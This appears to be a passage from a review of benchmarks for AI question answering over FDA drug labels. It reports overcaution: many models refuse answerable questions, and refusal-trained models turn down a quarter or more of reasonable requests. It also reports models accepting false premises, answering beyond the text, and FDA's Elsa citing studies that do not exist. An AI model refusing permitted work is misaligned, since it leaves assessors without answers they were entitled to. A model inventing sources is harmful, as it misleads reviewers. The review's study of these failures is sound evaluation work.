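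A harder test could reuse the benchmark's answerable questions. Testers would ask each question twice, once with the original label and once with every passage that answers it deleted. The model should answer the first time and refuse the second, and the wording of the question would not reveal which version of the label it had.

### Refusal rates of the ten models

The table shows how the models behaved when they read the whole label.

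| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | False refusals, factual | False refusals, multi-hop | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 0.789 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.1% | 16.9% | 20.8% | 0.756 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 16.9% | 34.1% | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 0.731 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.3% | 19.7% | 30.8% | 0.725 |
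| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 20.3% | 33.1% | 0.717 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99.4% | 19.6% | 37.3% | 0.710 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.7% | 20.8% | 34.8% | 0.709 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 20.7% | 36.6% | 0.701 |
| Average | 96.6% | 17.4% | 28.2% | 0.738 |

Nine of the ten models refused at least 96% of the unanswerable questions. Their main fault was refusing too often. The average model also refused more than a sixth of the factual questions and more than a quarter of the multi-hop ones.

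Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. It had the fewest false refusals of both kinds but answered 22.6% (about 890) of the unanswerable questions. Synonyms are unlikely to be the main reason, because other strong models were given the same labels and refused almost every time. Opus may have answered from general medical knowledge. It may also have written a sentence saying the label doesn't cover the subject, instead of the required NOT_ANSWERABLE, and the scoring may have missed some of those replies. Reading a few dozen of the 890 answers would show whether Opus has a safety problem, because it answers from outside the label, or only a formatting problem.

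### How the mix of questions changes the score

Refusal F1 combines the precision and recall of a model's refusals. For GPT-5.2, the published rates give these counts:

- **Correct refusals:** 0.987 × 3,935 = 3,884
- **False refusals:** 0.207 × 9,888 + 0.366 × 3,400 = 3,291

Precision is therefore 3,884 / (3,884 + 3,291) = 0.54. With a recall of 0.987, F1 is 0.70, which matches the published score.

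The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 also gives 0.70, but its published score is 0.731. To reach that score with the same false refusals, Opus would have had to refuse about 82% of the unanswerable questions instead of 77%. The other nine scores are within 0.02 of the values calculated from their rates. The paper does not explain the gap for Opus, but the two figures may come from different rules for recognizing a refusal.

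As with the question filters, precision depends on the mix of items, here the share of questions that are unanswerable. That share is 23% in FDARxBench. The table shows what precision would be at other shares if each model still refused the same proportions of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Share unanswerable | GPT-5.2 precision | GPT-5.2 F1 | Opus 4.6 precision | Opus 4.6 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
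| 50% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 23% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

If only one question in 20 were unanswerable, about five out of six refusals by GPT-5.2 would be wrong, and assessors would soon learn to ignore them. Opus also has a higher F1 than GPT-5.2 when few questions are unanswerable, although GPT-5.2 has the higher F1 when half are. Nobody has published how often assessors' questions have no answer in the label, so the benchmark's F1 scores cannot show which model would suit them better. The rates at which each model refuses answerable and unanswerable questions are more useful, because anyone can combine them with their own mix of questions.

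Xiong and colleagues emphasize precision because they regard invented answers as the critical failure. But their scores imply that refusing is the positive result, in which case an invented answer lowers recall, and precision falls when a model refuses questions that the document answers.

F1 also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right. Llama 3.1 8B has the best refusal F1 of the ten models, partly because it attempts most multi-hop questions. But it gets only 25.6% of all multi-hop questions right and refuses 17.9%, so its answers to more than half are graded as wrong.

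### How much accuracy refusals cost

False refusals can explain part of the gap between a model's score when given the gold passages and its score when given the whole label. GPT-5.1's accuracy on factual questions falls from 0.810 to 0.546, a loss of 0.264, and its false refusal rate on those questions is 0.197. On multi-hop questions, its score falls by 0.344 and its false refusal rate is 0.308.

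Refusals therefore account for at most 75% of the factual loss and at most 90% of the multi-hop loss. These limits assume that GPT-5.1 would have answered every refused question correctly, but it would certainly have got some wrong, as it does even with the gold passages alone.

It is more realistic to assume that GPT-5.1 would have got about two-thirds of the refused questions right, as it did with the questions it answered. Refusals would then explain about half of the factual loss and 60% of the multi-hop loss. Even these estimates may be too high if GPT-5.1 tends to refuse the harder questions.

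For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper limits are 48% and 58%, so other causes must account for at least half of its factual loss. Opus's refusal rate on multi-hop questions was 17 percentage points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its score was only 5.5 points higher. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that reducing refusals would not raise accuracy by the same amount.

Some refusals counted as false may also be right, for instance when the software removed the table that contained the answer. Faulty questions are probably a more common cause. Many multi-hop questions, like the one about Gleostine, assume a connection that the label does not make. A careful reader could well refuse to explain such a connection, which may be one reason false refusals are so much more common on multi-hop questions. People could read 100 of the refused multi-hop questions to find out how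 many should have been answered.

False refusals also occur outside drug labels. On *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 26% of questions despite having enough information to answer, Llama 3.1 8B declined 21%, and the larger Qwen3 235B declined 12%.

### Six kinds of defect

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests six reasons that a document may fail to answer a question, including a missing fact. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent of each for drug labels.

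| Defect | Example from RefusalBench | Possible equivalent for a drug label |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or sports equipment | A question about the maximum dose of Wakix that doesn't specify the patient group |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | Two sections give different maximum doses for the same patients |
| Missing information | The text does not name the CEO | The label has no data on taking the drug with food |
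| False premise | A question about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | A question about injecting a drug that comes only as a tablet |
| Wrong level of detail | The average income in a city, when the text has only two people's salaries | The half-life in people over 80, when the label has one figure for all adults |
| Opinion or prediction | Which painting is more beautiful, given only their dimensions | Whether the drug is better than a competitor |

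Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity, the text has a slight flaw that a competent reader can resolve, so the model should still answer. At medium and high intensity, the model should refuse. Low-intensity questions therefore measure false refusals, and they test overcaution more harshly than ordinary questions do.

Muhamed and colleagues began with 200 questions that leading models could answer correctly, so that any failure would come from the defects added later. Half came with one Wikipedia passage and half with ten passages, of which at most five were relevant. Four models then altered the questions or passages, following 176 written instructions, and the team kept only the results that all four models approved. This produced 1,600 questions with one passage and 1,506 with several. An expert checked 180 of each and approved 93.1% of the single-passage questions and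 88.3% of the others.

Requiring all four approvals was sensible because the models approved their own alterations more often than those made by other models. On the single-passage questions, the rates were 91% and 82%.

A model gets credit for a refusal only if it also gives the right one of the six reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on single-passage questions, at 73.0%. On questions with several passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, at 47.4%.

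These scores are much lower than FDARxBench's 96.6%, partly because models also had to name the reason for refusing. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-passage questions, but when it correctly refused, it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time. It also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly refused only 17.8% of answerable questions, but it answered 21.5% of the unanswerable ones. Across the models tested, those that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other.

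On single-passage questions, models correctly identified missing information 76% to 98% of the time, but none exceeded 31.1% when the text had the wrong level of detail. They also often mislabeled other defects as missing information. FDARxBench's unanswerable questions all involve missing information, the easiest of the six defects, so its high refusal rates are weak evidence of how models would handle an ambiguous question or a contradictory label.

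The reason for a refusal matters to assessors. If two sections of a label disagree, they need to see both figures, whereas if the question left out the patient group, they only have to add it. FDARxBench uses a single code for all refusals, which cannot show the reason. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of multi-hop questions for models that can search, separates refusals that identify the real problem from those that give a wrong reason or none. It tests ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than any in FDARxBench or RefusalBench.

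### When the question leaves out a fact

A complete document is no help if the person asking has left out something essential. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DoseBench, a set of 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about the common painkillers acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen.

The model must answer yes, no or "ambiguous". In one question, a person asks whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg didn't work well enough. The right answer is "ambiguous", because the person does not say when they took the first dose. Two annotators applied the dosing rules on the products' labels and agreed on 222 of the 230 answers. In the final set, 74 answers are yes, 114 are no and 42 are ambiguous.

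Kousar and colleagues tested eight models with four prompts. The standard prompt contained only the question and instructions on how to reply. The other three added a checklist of things to consider, including missing information, a sheet of facts from the labels, or both. The table shows results for the two newest models. False approvals are the share of forbidden doses the model allowed, and the third figure for each model is the share of ambiguous questions it recognized as ambiguous.

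| Prompt | GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous recognized | GPT-5.6-terra: accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

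Supplying the drug facts raised the accuracy of all eight models, but six of them became worse at identifying questions that lacked a necessary fact. GPT-5.4-mini recognized 29 of the 42 ambiguous questions without the drug facts and 14 with them. A model given the rules may apply them without checking whether it has all the information they require. The same could happen when an assessor supplies a drug label and asks for "the maximum dose" without specifying which patients.

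By contrast, the checklist stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving any forbidden dose, but made it so cautious that its accuracy fell below the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering yes. With both additions, GPT-5.4-mini made fewer false approvals than with the standard prompt and was about as accurate. However, the sample of ambiguous questions is small, and some are ambiguous because they call for clinical judgment, not because a fact is missing.

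### False premises and false denials

Older models often accepted a false premise even when they could supply the correct fact. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests that treated a medicine's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. One example is a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. The models matched brand and generic names almost perfectly when asked directly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 misleading requests. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, 21 of the 50.

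Simple changes to the prompt helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. These models are now out of date, so their compliance rates are mainly of historical interest.

A newer problem is the opposite one, in which a model denies something only because its sources don't mention it. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) study this using the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items. They asked 27 models 300 questions about items added after the date of the documents the models could search.

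One question was how many armor points "copper horse armor" gives, but the documents covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered that the documents did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and therefore gave 0 points, when it actually gives 4.

If a drug label has no food study, it would be a mistake for a model to answer that food has no effect on the drug. An assessor who trusted that answer might leave a necessary study out of a guidance. A test should therefore count "there is no effect" as wrong and "the label gives no data on this" as a correct refusal. A grader that looks only for negative wording could confuse the two.

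Thakur and colleagues count only the second kind of reply as correct. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average rate of correct refusals rose from 17.1% with no documents to 56.4% when a search supplied five passages. It fell to 46.4% when the model could request more searches, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first refused a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. More text gives a model more chances to find something that only resembles the answer, especially in a drug label that lists many similar doses.

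Newer and larger models were not reliably better at refusing, although the larger ones answered more accurately. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help either. When models had no documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct refusals for 8 of the 13 that Thakur and colleagues could test with and without it, and increased them for none. When models had documents, the effect varied by model. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) similarly found, in a test of instructions for robots, that models in the GPT-5.4 family refused less often when they used more reasoning effort.

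### Questions with a partial answer

A label may answer only part of a question. For example, an assessor may ask for the dose in moderate and in severe liver impairment when the label covers only moderate impairment. The best reply gives the dose for moderate impairment and states that the label has none for severe impairment. FDARxBench's prompt allows only a full answer or NOT_ANSWERABLE, and none of its question types is designed to test partial answers.

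Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scores each part of a question separately. His pilot study uses five three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration and the cost of a master's degree. For each question, he supplied six sets of reference text, each covering one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 combinations of question and text five times.

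The first prompt told the models only that the text was their reference material. Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts of the questions that the text did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part that it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. The instruction rarely kept the models from answering parts that the text did cover. Claude answered all of them, and Llama failed to answer 7%.

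In most of the remaining errors, the answer was more certain than the text. For example, most programs require an English test score of 6.5 according to the text, but a model answered that the required score is 6.5. In an answer about a drug label, the same mistake would turn "may increase exposure" into "increases exposure", or drop "in most patients" from a dosing rule.

Unsupported claims are hard to grade. Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, found that Claude's answers added one to 2% of the covered parts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, put the rate at 17% for the same answers. The study is small, and one person wrote and labeled it, but the gap is large enough to show that a low rate from a single judge is weak evidence that such claims are rare.

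Checks that compare each claim with the document can also penalize correct refusals. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a standard tool that measures the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A claim-by-claim check for drug labels should leave such statements out of the count.

Some replies contain both a refusal and an answer. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering on Korean policy reports, puts these hedged answers in a separate category. Mohammadi's scoring still counts a claim when it is hedged, so "I don't know, but it is usually 10 mg" would be an unsupported answer. Mohammadi's rule is safer for doses, because a reader may remember the number and forget the warning.

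### Checking whether the text is sufficient

Testers can also check whether the supplied text is sufficient before they grade the model's answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance to apply this definition, so a program can apply it to new questions.

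The text must contain all the necessary information and allow only one answer. If a question about the maximum dose of Wakix doesn't specify which patients, the label would be insufficient under a strict reading of this requirement, even though it contains every relevant number.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult question-text pairs, and it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. They then used it to sort questions from three existing benchmarks. Leading models of the time usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, but they were still right 35% to 62% of the time because they could fill gaps from memory or guess correctly.

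Correct answers that the document does not support are useful from an ordinary assistant, but they are grounding failures for an assessor who needs a source. *S2G-RAG* (2026) applies the stricter standard by requiring its judge to label a text insufficient unless it clearly supports an answer, even if the judge could answer from its training. The judge must also list the missing facts.

A similar check on FDARxBench could find questions marked unanswerable that the label answers in other words, and questions marked answerable that the label does not settle. Even a checker that is 93% accurate would make about 1,200 mistakes on the 17,223 questions, so people would need to review the questions it flags.

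### Setting the cost of a wrong answer

Accuracy treats a refusal like a wrong dose, although a wrong dose can do much more harm. A score can reflect the difference by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

expected score = p − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and a refusal scores 0. The model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 90% when c = 9.

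The published rates for FDARxBench imply the following totals. Wrong answers include all answers to unanswerable questions and vague replies that GPT-5.1 graded as not attempted.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6,767 | 7,009 | 5,814 |
| Correct refusals | 3,884 | 3,046 | 3,848 |
| False refusals | 3,291 | 1,689 | 1,924 |
| Wrong answers | 3,281 | 5,479 | 5,637 |

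On answerable questions, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest accuracy of the three models, with 242 more right answers than GPT-5.2, but it also has about 1,360 more wrong ones. Opus therefore scores higher than GPT-5.2 on these questions only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.18 of the credit for a right one. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best refusal F1, has the fewest right answers and the most wrong ones.

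If a correct refusal also earns 1 point and c is 1, GPT-5.2 scores 0.43 per question, Opus 0.27 and Llama 0.23. A program that refused every question would also score 0.23, and at c = 3 it would beat all three models.

This does not mean assessors would be better off without the models. A large penalty c also multiplies the effect of GPT-5.1's overly strict grading, so the resulting scores would be misleading without more human grades.

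The right value of c also depends on the citation. If a model gives a wrong dose and cites the passage it misread, an assessor can find the mistake in seconds. A wrong dose with no useful citation may go unnoticed. A test could therefore set a lower penalty for wrong answers that cite the misread passage than for those with no useful citation.

Even with a clear penalty, a model can follow the rule only if it can judge how likely it is to be right. The models in RefusalBench could not do this. When Muhamed and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in each reply, the models chose the highest level, 90% to 100%, for more than 73% of replies, but only 40% to 69% of those replies were correct. Joren and colleagues had a small separate model decide when to answer, based on the main model's confidence and whether the text was sufficient. This raised the share of given answers that were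 correct by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

### Teaching models when to refuse

Training a model to refuse more often is easier than training it to refuse the right questions. Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that other teams had trained to refuse, including *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning and also trains the model to explain what is missing. All three refused more questions but gave fewer right answers. The clearest example was Trust-Align 3B, which correctly refused 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. None of the three did clearly better than models without this training that had a similar balance between refusing and answering.

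Chen and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale. After training on 300 misleading requests with clear rejections, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 misleading requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance, but rejecting 25% to 40% of reasonable requests would be a serious problem for an assessor.

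RefusalBench offers some evidence that training can improve both refusing and answering. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 2, one trained to imitate good answers and one further trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The second version refused more accurately at every size and answered more accurately at every size except 7 billion parameters. Refusal accuracy started very low, though, and even the largest OLMo 2 model correctly refused only 19.3% of the time.

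Prompts are easier to change. Mohammadi's one-sentence instruction to abstain worked well when the text lacked the answer. He reports that *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found the same for small models, but that the instruction did not work when the text was misleading. Such an instruction may therefore help less with drug labels, where doses for other patient groups can mislead a model.

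A prompt change that reduces false refusals would be more useful for FDARxBench. For example, the prompt could require a model to cite the closest passages before it refuses and to name the fact they lack. An assessor can quickly check a reply that section 12.3 describes absorption but gives no data with food. The requirement might also make the model recheck the label before it refuses, and running both prompts on the same questions would show whether it does.

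## Evidence from complete question-answering systems

In FDARxBench's full-label condition, the model always receives the right label. A complete system must choose the document, find the passage, answer from it and cite it. Published tests of such systems show many of the same faults as tests of single steps, including lost tables, misread passages and false refusals. They also show faithful answers drawn from the wrong document, a fault that FDARxBench cannot detect.

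### Searching FDA's guidance documents

FDA has published more than 2,700 guidance documents, but its existing tools can search them only by filters and words in titles. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from FDA and IBM tested Golden Retriever, an IBM tool that retrieves text and passes it to a language model. The tool searched 711 documents relevant to clinical reviewers. An analyst wrote questions and expected answers from 112 of these documents, and three clinicians graded the tool's answers.

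The team compared five models on ten questions and chose the best, GPT-4 Turbo, for the main test. It had selected the five from those available in 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4 Turbo gave answers without inaccuracies 86.6% of the time, but that figure includes the 17.0% of answers that were incomplete. Only 69.6% were fully correct. The published counts by question type are:

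| Question type | Questions | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Open-ended or prompted | 51 | 37 | 11 | 3 |
| List | 26 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Answer in a table | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 112 | 78 | 19 | 15 |

Proestel and colleagues traced each of the 15 failures to a cause:

- **Wrong document:** 4
- **Wrong section of a document:** 4
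- **Text lost or garbled when the software read a table:** 3
- **Poor or confusing wording by the model:** 3
- **Hallucination, meaning a clearly false statement that the text did not support:** 1

In 11 of the 15 cases, the fault arose before GPT-4 Turbo began to write. A stronger model would not have fixed those, but better search and table conversion might have. To save space, the team also gave the model only two words of context on either side of each retrieved piece of text, which probably hurt the results. Current models don't need that limit.

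The tool cited the expected document for 89.2% of questions, all but about 12. The team attributed only four failures to the use of a wrong document, so several answers probably passed without the expected source. Another guidance document may have contained the same information, or it may have been in GPT-4 Turbo's training data.

The clinicians also gave credit for useful additions. Of the 78 fully correct answers, 38 contained helpful information beyond the expected answer. FDARxBench's judge might have rejected some of these, because it cannot check extra details against the label.

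Proestel and colleagues concluded that the tool could help staff find the right document, but that people would still have to check its answers against the source.

### Listing side effects from drug labels

AskFDALabel, a tool from FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research, does a narrower job. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling*, describe how it works:

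1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, identifies the drug and the type of task in the user's question.
2. An ordinary database query fetches the drug's latest label from FDALabel. Unlike a search by similarity, it returns only exact matches to the query.
3. The model reads the relevant sections and lists the side effects.

The team tested AskFDALabel on 200 labels in which reviewers had already marked every side effect, about 70 per label. Its F1 was 0.911 when it received the same text as the reviewers and 0.859 when it had to fetch the current labels itself, or 0.870 with a higher limit on output length.

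These scores depend on loose matching, and the 0.911 falls to 0.827 with exact matching. The higher figure counts terms as matches if a language model classified them as having the same meaning, and these included "injection site reaction" and "infusion-related reaction". The first is usually a local skin reaction, while the second can affect the whole body.

The F1 score of 0.911 is much higher than the 55% of factual questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly from whole labels, mainly because F1 gives partial credit. If a label lists 70 side effects and a tool finds 64 of them but adds six wrong ones, its F1 is 2 × 64 / (70 + 70) = 0.91. In FDARxBench, an answer gets no credit if it leaves out a major element or adds an unsupported clinical fact. AskFDALabel found 93.9% of the side effects on average, but if its misses were independent, it would find all of a set of ten only 53% of the time.

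The task is also easier because side effects appear in predictable sections, often in standard terms, and the tool doesn't have to work out which of several doses applies to a patient. The reviewers' lists were meant to be complete, so a correct extra term is less likely to count as an error than a correct extra detail in an FDARxBench answer. Because every label in the test has side effects to list, the tool never has to refuse to answer.

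AskFDALabel's highest score, an F1 of 0.978, came from deciding whether each of 211 drugs carries a risk of liver injury. Its answers initially disagreed with an older expert list on 14 drugs, which gave an F1 of 0.956. Wu, Fang and colleagues then checked the 14 labels, found the tool's answer defensible for seven, and counted those as correct. They did not check the drugs on which the tool and the list agreed, so the adjustment could only raise the score. Because most of the drugs carry a risk, a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.84.

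### The wrong version or the wrong product

Four of those seven disagreements arose because the label had changed since the experts read it. For example, ketamine's label did not mention liver injury before 2020 but gained a subsection on it in 2021.

Suppose a system still had the 2019 ketamine label, and an assessor asked whether the label warns of liver injury. The system could report that it has no such warning. That answer would be grounded, and a grader using the same label would mark it correct. But the answer would be wrong about the current label, and an assessor who checked the source would miss the mistake unless they noticed the date.

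Outdated reference answers cause the opposite error. AskFDALabel listed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, as a side effect of the anthrax drug raxibacumab. The reviewers had not listed it because their copy of the label predated a 2021 update. Each answer was correct for the version of the label it was based on, but the tool's answer was counted as a false alarm.

Retrieving the label for the wrong product can be just as misleading. AskFDALabel found no liver concern for the antifungal drug clotrimazole because it had fetched the label for a product applied to the skin. The expert list recorded some concern, and the team's liver specialists advised focusing on products given by mouth or injection. The tool's fixed database query could not select labels by route of administration or dosage form.

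FDARxBench could test for both problems by putting several versions and products into one search collection, asking about facts that differ between them, and requiring each answer to name the version it used. Some questions should be about an earlier date, so that a system that always chose the newest version would fail them. An assessor may need to know what a label contained when FDA approved a particular generic.

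### Filtering by version and scope

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, a system a Chinese company built to prevent such mistakes when answering questions from official documents. DeepKnown helps staff at public service desks answer questions about matters such as subsidies and filing deadlines. Two cities may publish nearly identical rules, or a new notice may repeat most of an old one, so similarity of wording can't show which one applies.

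When someone adds a document, DeepKnown's software records the document's issuer and dates, the region and people it covers, and any document it replaces. A language model extracts these details, and people review them. When a question arrives, the system removes documents that are not in force or are out of scope before it ranks the rest. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes one filter at a time, and refuses to answer if that doesn't help.

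With a strict filter, one wrong date in the records could exclude the right document. DeepKnown therefore excludes a document only when the extracted details are reliable enough. Otherwise, it uses those details only to adjust the document's ranking.

DeepKnown's developers compared it with Google's Gemini File Search, a ready-made service that searches uploaded files. Both systems received about 73,000 documents and the same 200 questions. GPT-5.5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 by the share of expected points it covered.

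| Question type | Questions | DeepKnown | Gemini File Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, answerable from one provision | 106 | 99.0 | 91.1 |
| Complex, with several conditions or documents | 81 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
| Only partly answerable | 13 | 92.3 | 73.1 |
| All | 200 | 97.7 | 88.1 |

The 9.6-point gap, calculated before rounding, is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the benefit of filtering because the two systems also use different language models, indexes and answer formats. Under the scoring rules, eight of Gemini's answers received zero, six because they were empty and two because they had no citations. If all eight had earned full marks, the gap would shrink by 4 points.

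The published examples don't settle the matter either. Wang, Jin and colleagues describe only one case of a newer document replacing an expired one, and both systems answered correctly. Since the developers also built the question set, an outside test would be more convincing. Running DeepKnown with its filters switched off would isolate their effect.

Gemini's other seven zero scores are more informative. They were for wrong answers that cited an average of 13 documents. Gemini put one district's allowance for certain doctoral graduates at 80,000 yuan, but the official rule gives 200,000. When asked for a city's housing targets, it cited 35 documents but gave figures for individual counties. Citing many sources does not prevent errors of scope, and it makes the answer slower to check.

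For drug labels, the equivalent filters would be product, route, dosage form and date. A filter on route could have prevented the clotrimazole mistake.

### Scoring the authority of a source

A correct fact can come from a weak source. For example, a side effect may appear both in the official label and in a database that copied it from the label, perhaps years earlier. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, DrugAudit, that gives more credit for the original source than for a copy.

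DrugAudit has 3,772 questions drawn from eight drug databases, including FDA's labels and its reports of side effects. It gives every recognized source a weight:

- **1.0** for official records and published research, such as FDA labels
- **0.7** for expert-curated databases, such as DrugBank
- **0.5** for databases that collect information from elsewhere, such as SIDER, which takes most of its side effects from labels

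An answer's primary-source rate is the average weight of its citations. An answer that cites a label (weight 1.0) and SIDER (weight 0.5) scores 0.75. If the reference answer cites SIDER, a system can still get credit for citing the label instead. The overall score, called the Evidence Index, is weighted 40% on the answer's correctness and 60% on its sources.

The team also built DrugClaw, a system that searches 57 drug data sources. Its linear mode searches once, while its graph mode links the evidence, checks whether there is enough and can search again. The table compares both modes with three other research agents and two models without search. DrugClaw and the three agents all run on GPT-5-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers.

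| System | Answer score | Primary-source rate | Evidence Index | Index with unreadable grades counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.685 | 0.918 | 0.632 | 0.504 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.656 | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.548 |
| GPT-5, no search | 0.401 | 0.714 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Biomni | 0.356 | 0.793 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.461 | 0.603 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| GPT-5-mini, no search | 0.268 | 0.817 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
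| ToolUniverse | 0.146 | 0.796 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

The last column matters because the judge failed to return a machine-readable grade for 47% of graph-mode answers and 30% of linear-mode ones, and the main results leave these answers out. If these answers count as wrong, graph mode falls just below GPT-5, while linear mode stays first.

DrugClaw's developers also made the questions in a way that favored it. They retrieved records through DrugClaw's own search connections, and Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote questions with those records as the answers. The other systems had to find the same facts in other ways.

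The primary-source rate is a weak test of grounding because a model can name an FDA label as its source from memory. GPT-5-mini scored 0.817 without searching. The benchmark's faithfulness score has a similar flaw, since a citation passes as long as it names the right database. Both measures show whether a system cites an authoritative source, but not whether it read that source or whether the source supports the claim.

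DrugClaw's refusals were also less accurate than the reported figures suggest. Wang, Li and colleagues report that 91% of refusals in linear mode and 97% in graph mode were correct, but they counted only refusals with readable grades. DrugClaw refused about 1,550 questions in linear mode and 1,820 in graph mode, but only 917 questions are of the type whose correct answer is that the database has no data. If all the others are answerable, DrugClaw wrongly refused at least 22% of those in linear mode and 32% in graph mode. The ten models in FDARxBench wrongly refused answerable questions at similar rates on average.

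DrugClaw also did poorly at combining facts. On 50 questions that required linking a drug to the protein it acts on and then to a disease, it scored about 0.06 in both modes, compared with 0.67 for DeepEvidence.

DrugClaw did much better on exact lookups. One question was how many reports of nausea the FDA's side-effect database has for the heart drug atenolol. The reference answer was 7,618, and DrugClaw answered 7,619 because the database had changed slightly during the day. Biomni answered 0. DeepEvidence answered 5,016,555, apparently the total for all drugs in the database.

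### FDA's staff assistant

FDA uses a general AI assistant called Elsa, which it launched in June 2025 for staff ranging from scientific reviewers to investigators. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, found that some employees considered it accurate and helpful, while others reported wrong answers.

Later that month, FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff use it on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. He then clarified to Regulatory Focus (2025), a trade publication, that this applied only when Elsa worked from document libraries. He acknowledged that without them it could hallucinate like any other language model.

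The claim is too strong even for systems that work from document libraries. Golden Retriever and Gemini File Search also worked this way and supplied citations, but both gave wrong answers. Requiring a model to cite its sources makes its answers easier to check but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

Employees soon described more serious errors to CNN. According to Futurism's account of CNN's report, Elsa often cited studies that don't exist and could not answer basic questions, such as how many times a company had applied for FDA approval. One employee reported losing time to the "heightened vigilance" it required. Medical Economics cites a separate STAT News report in which a staff member described invented studies and regulatory citations.

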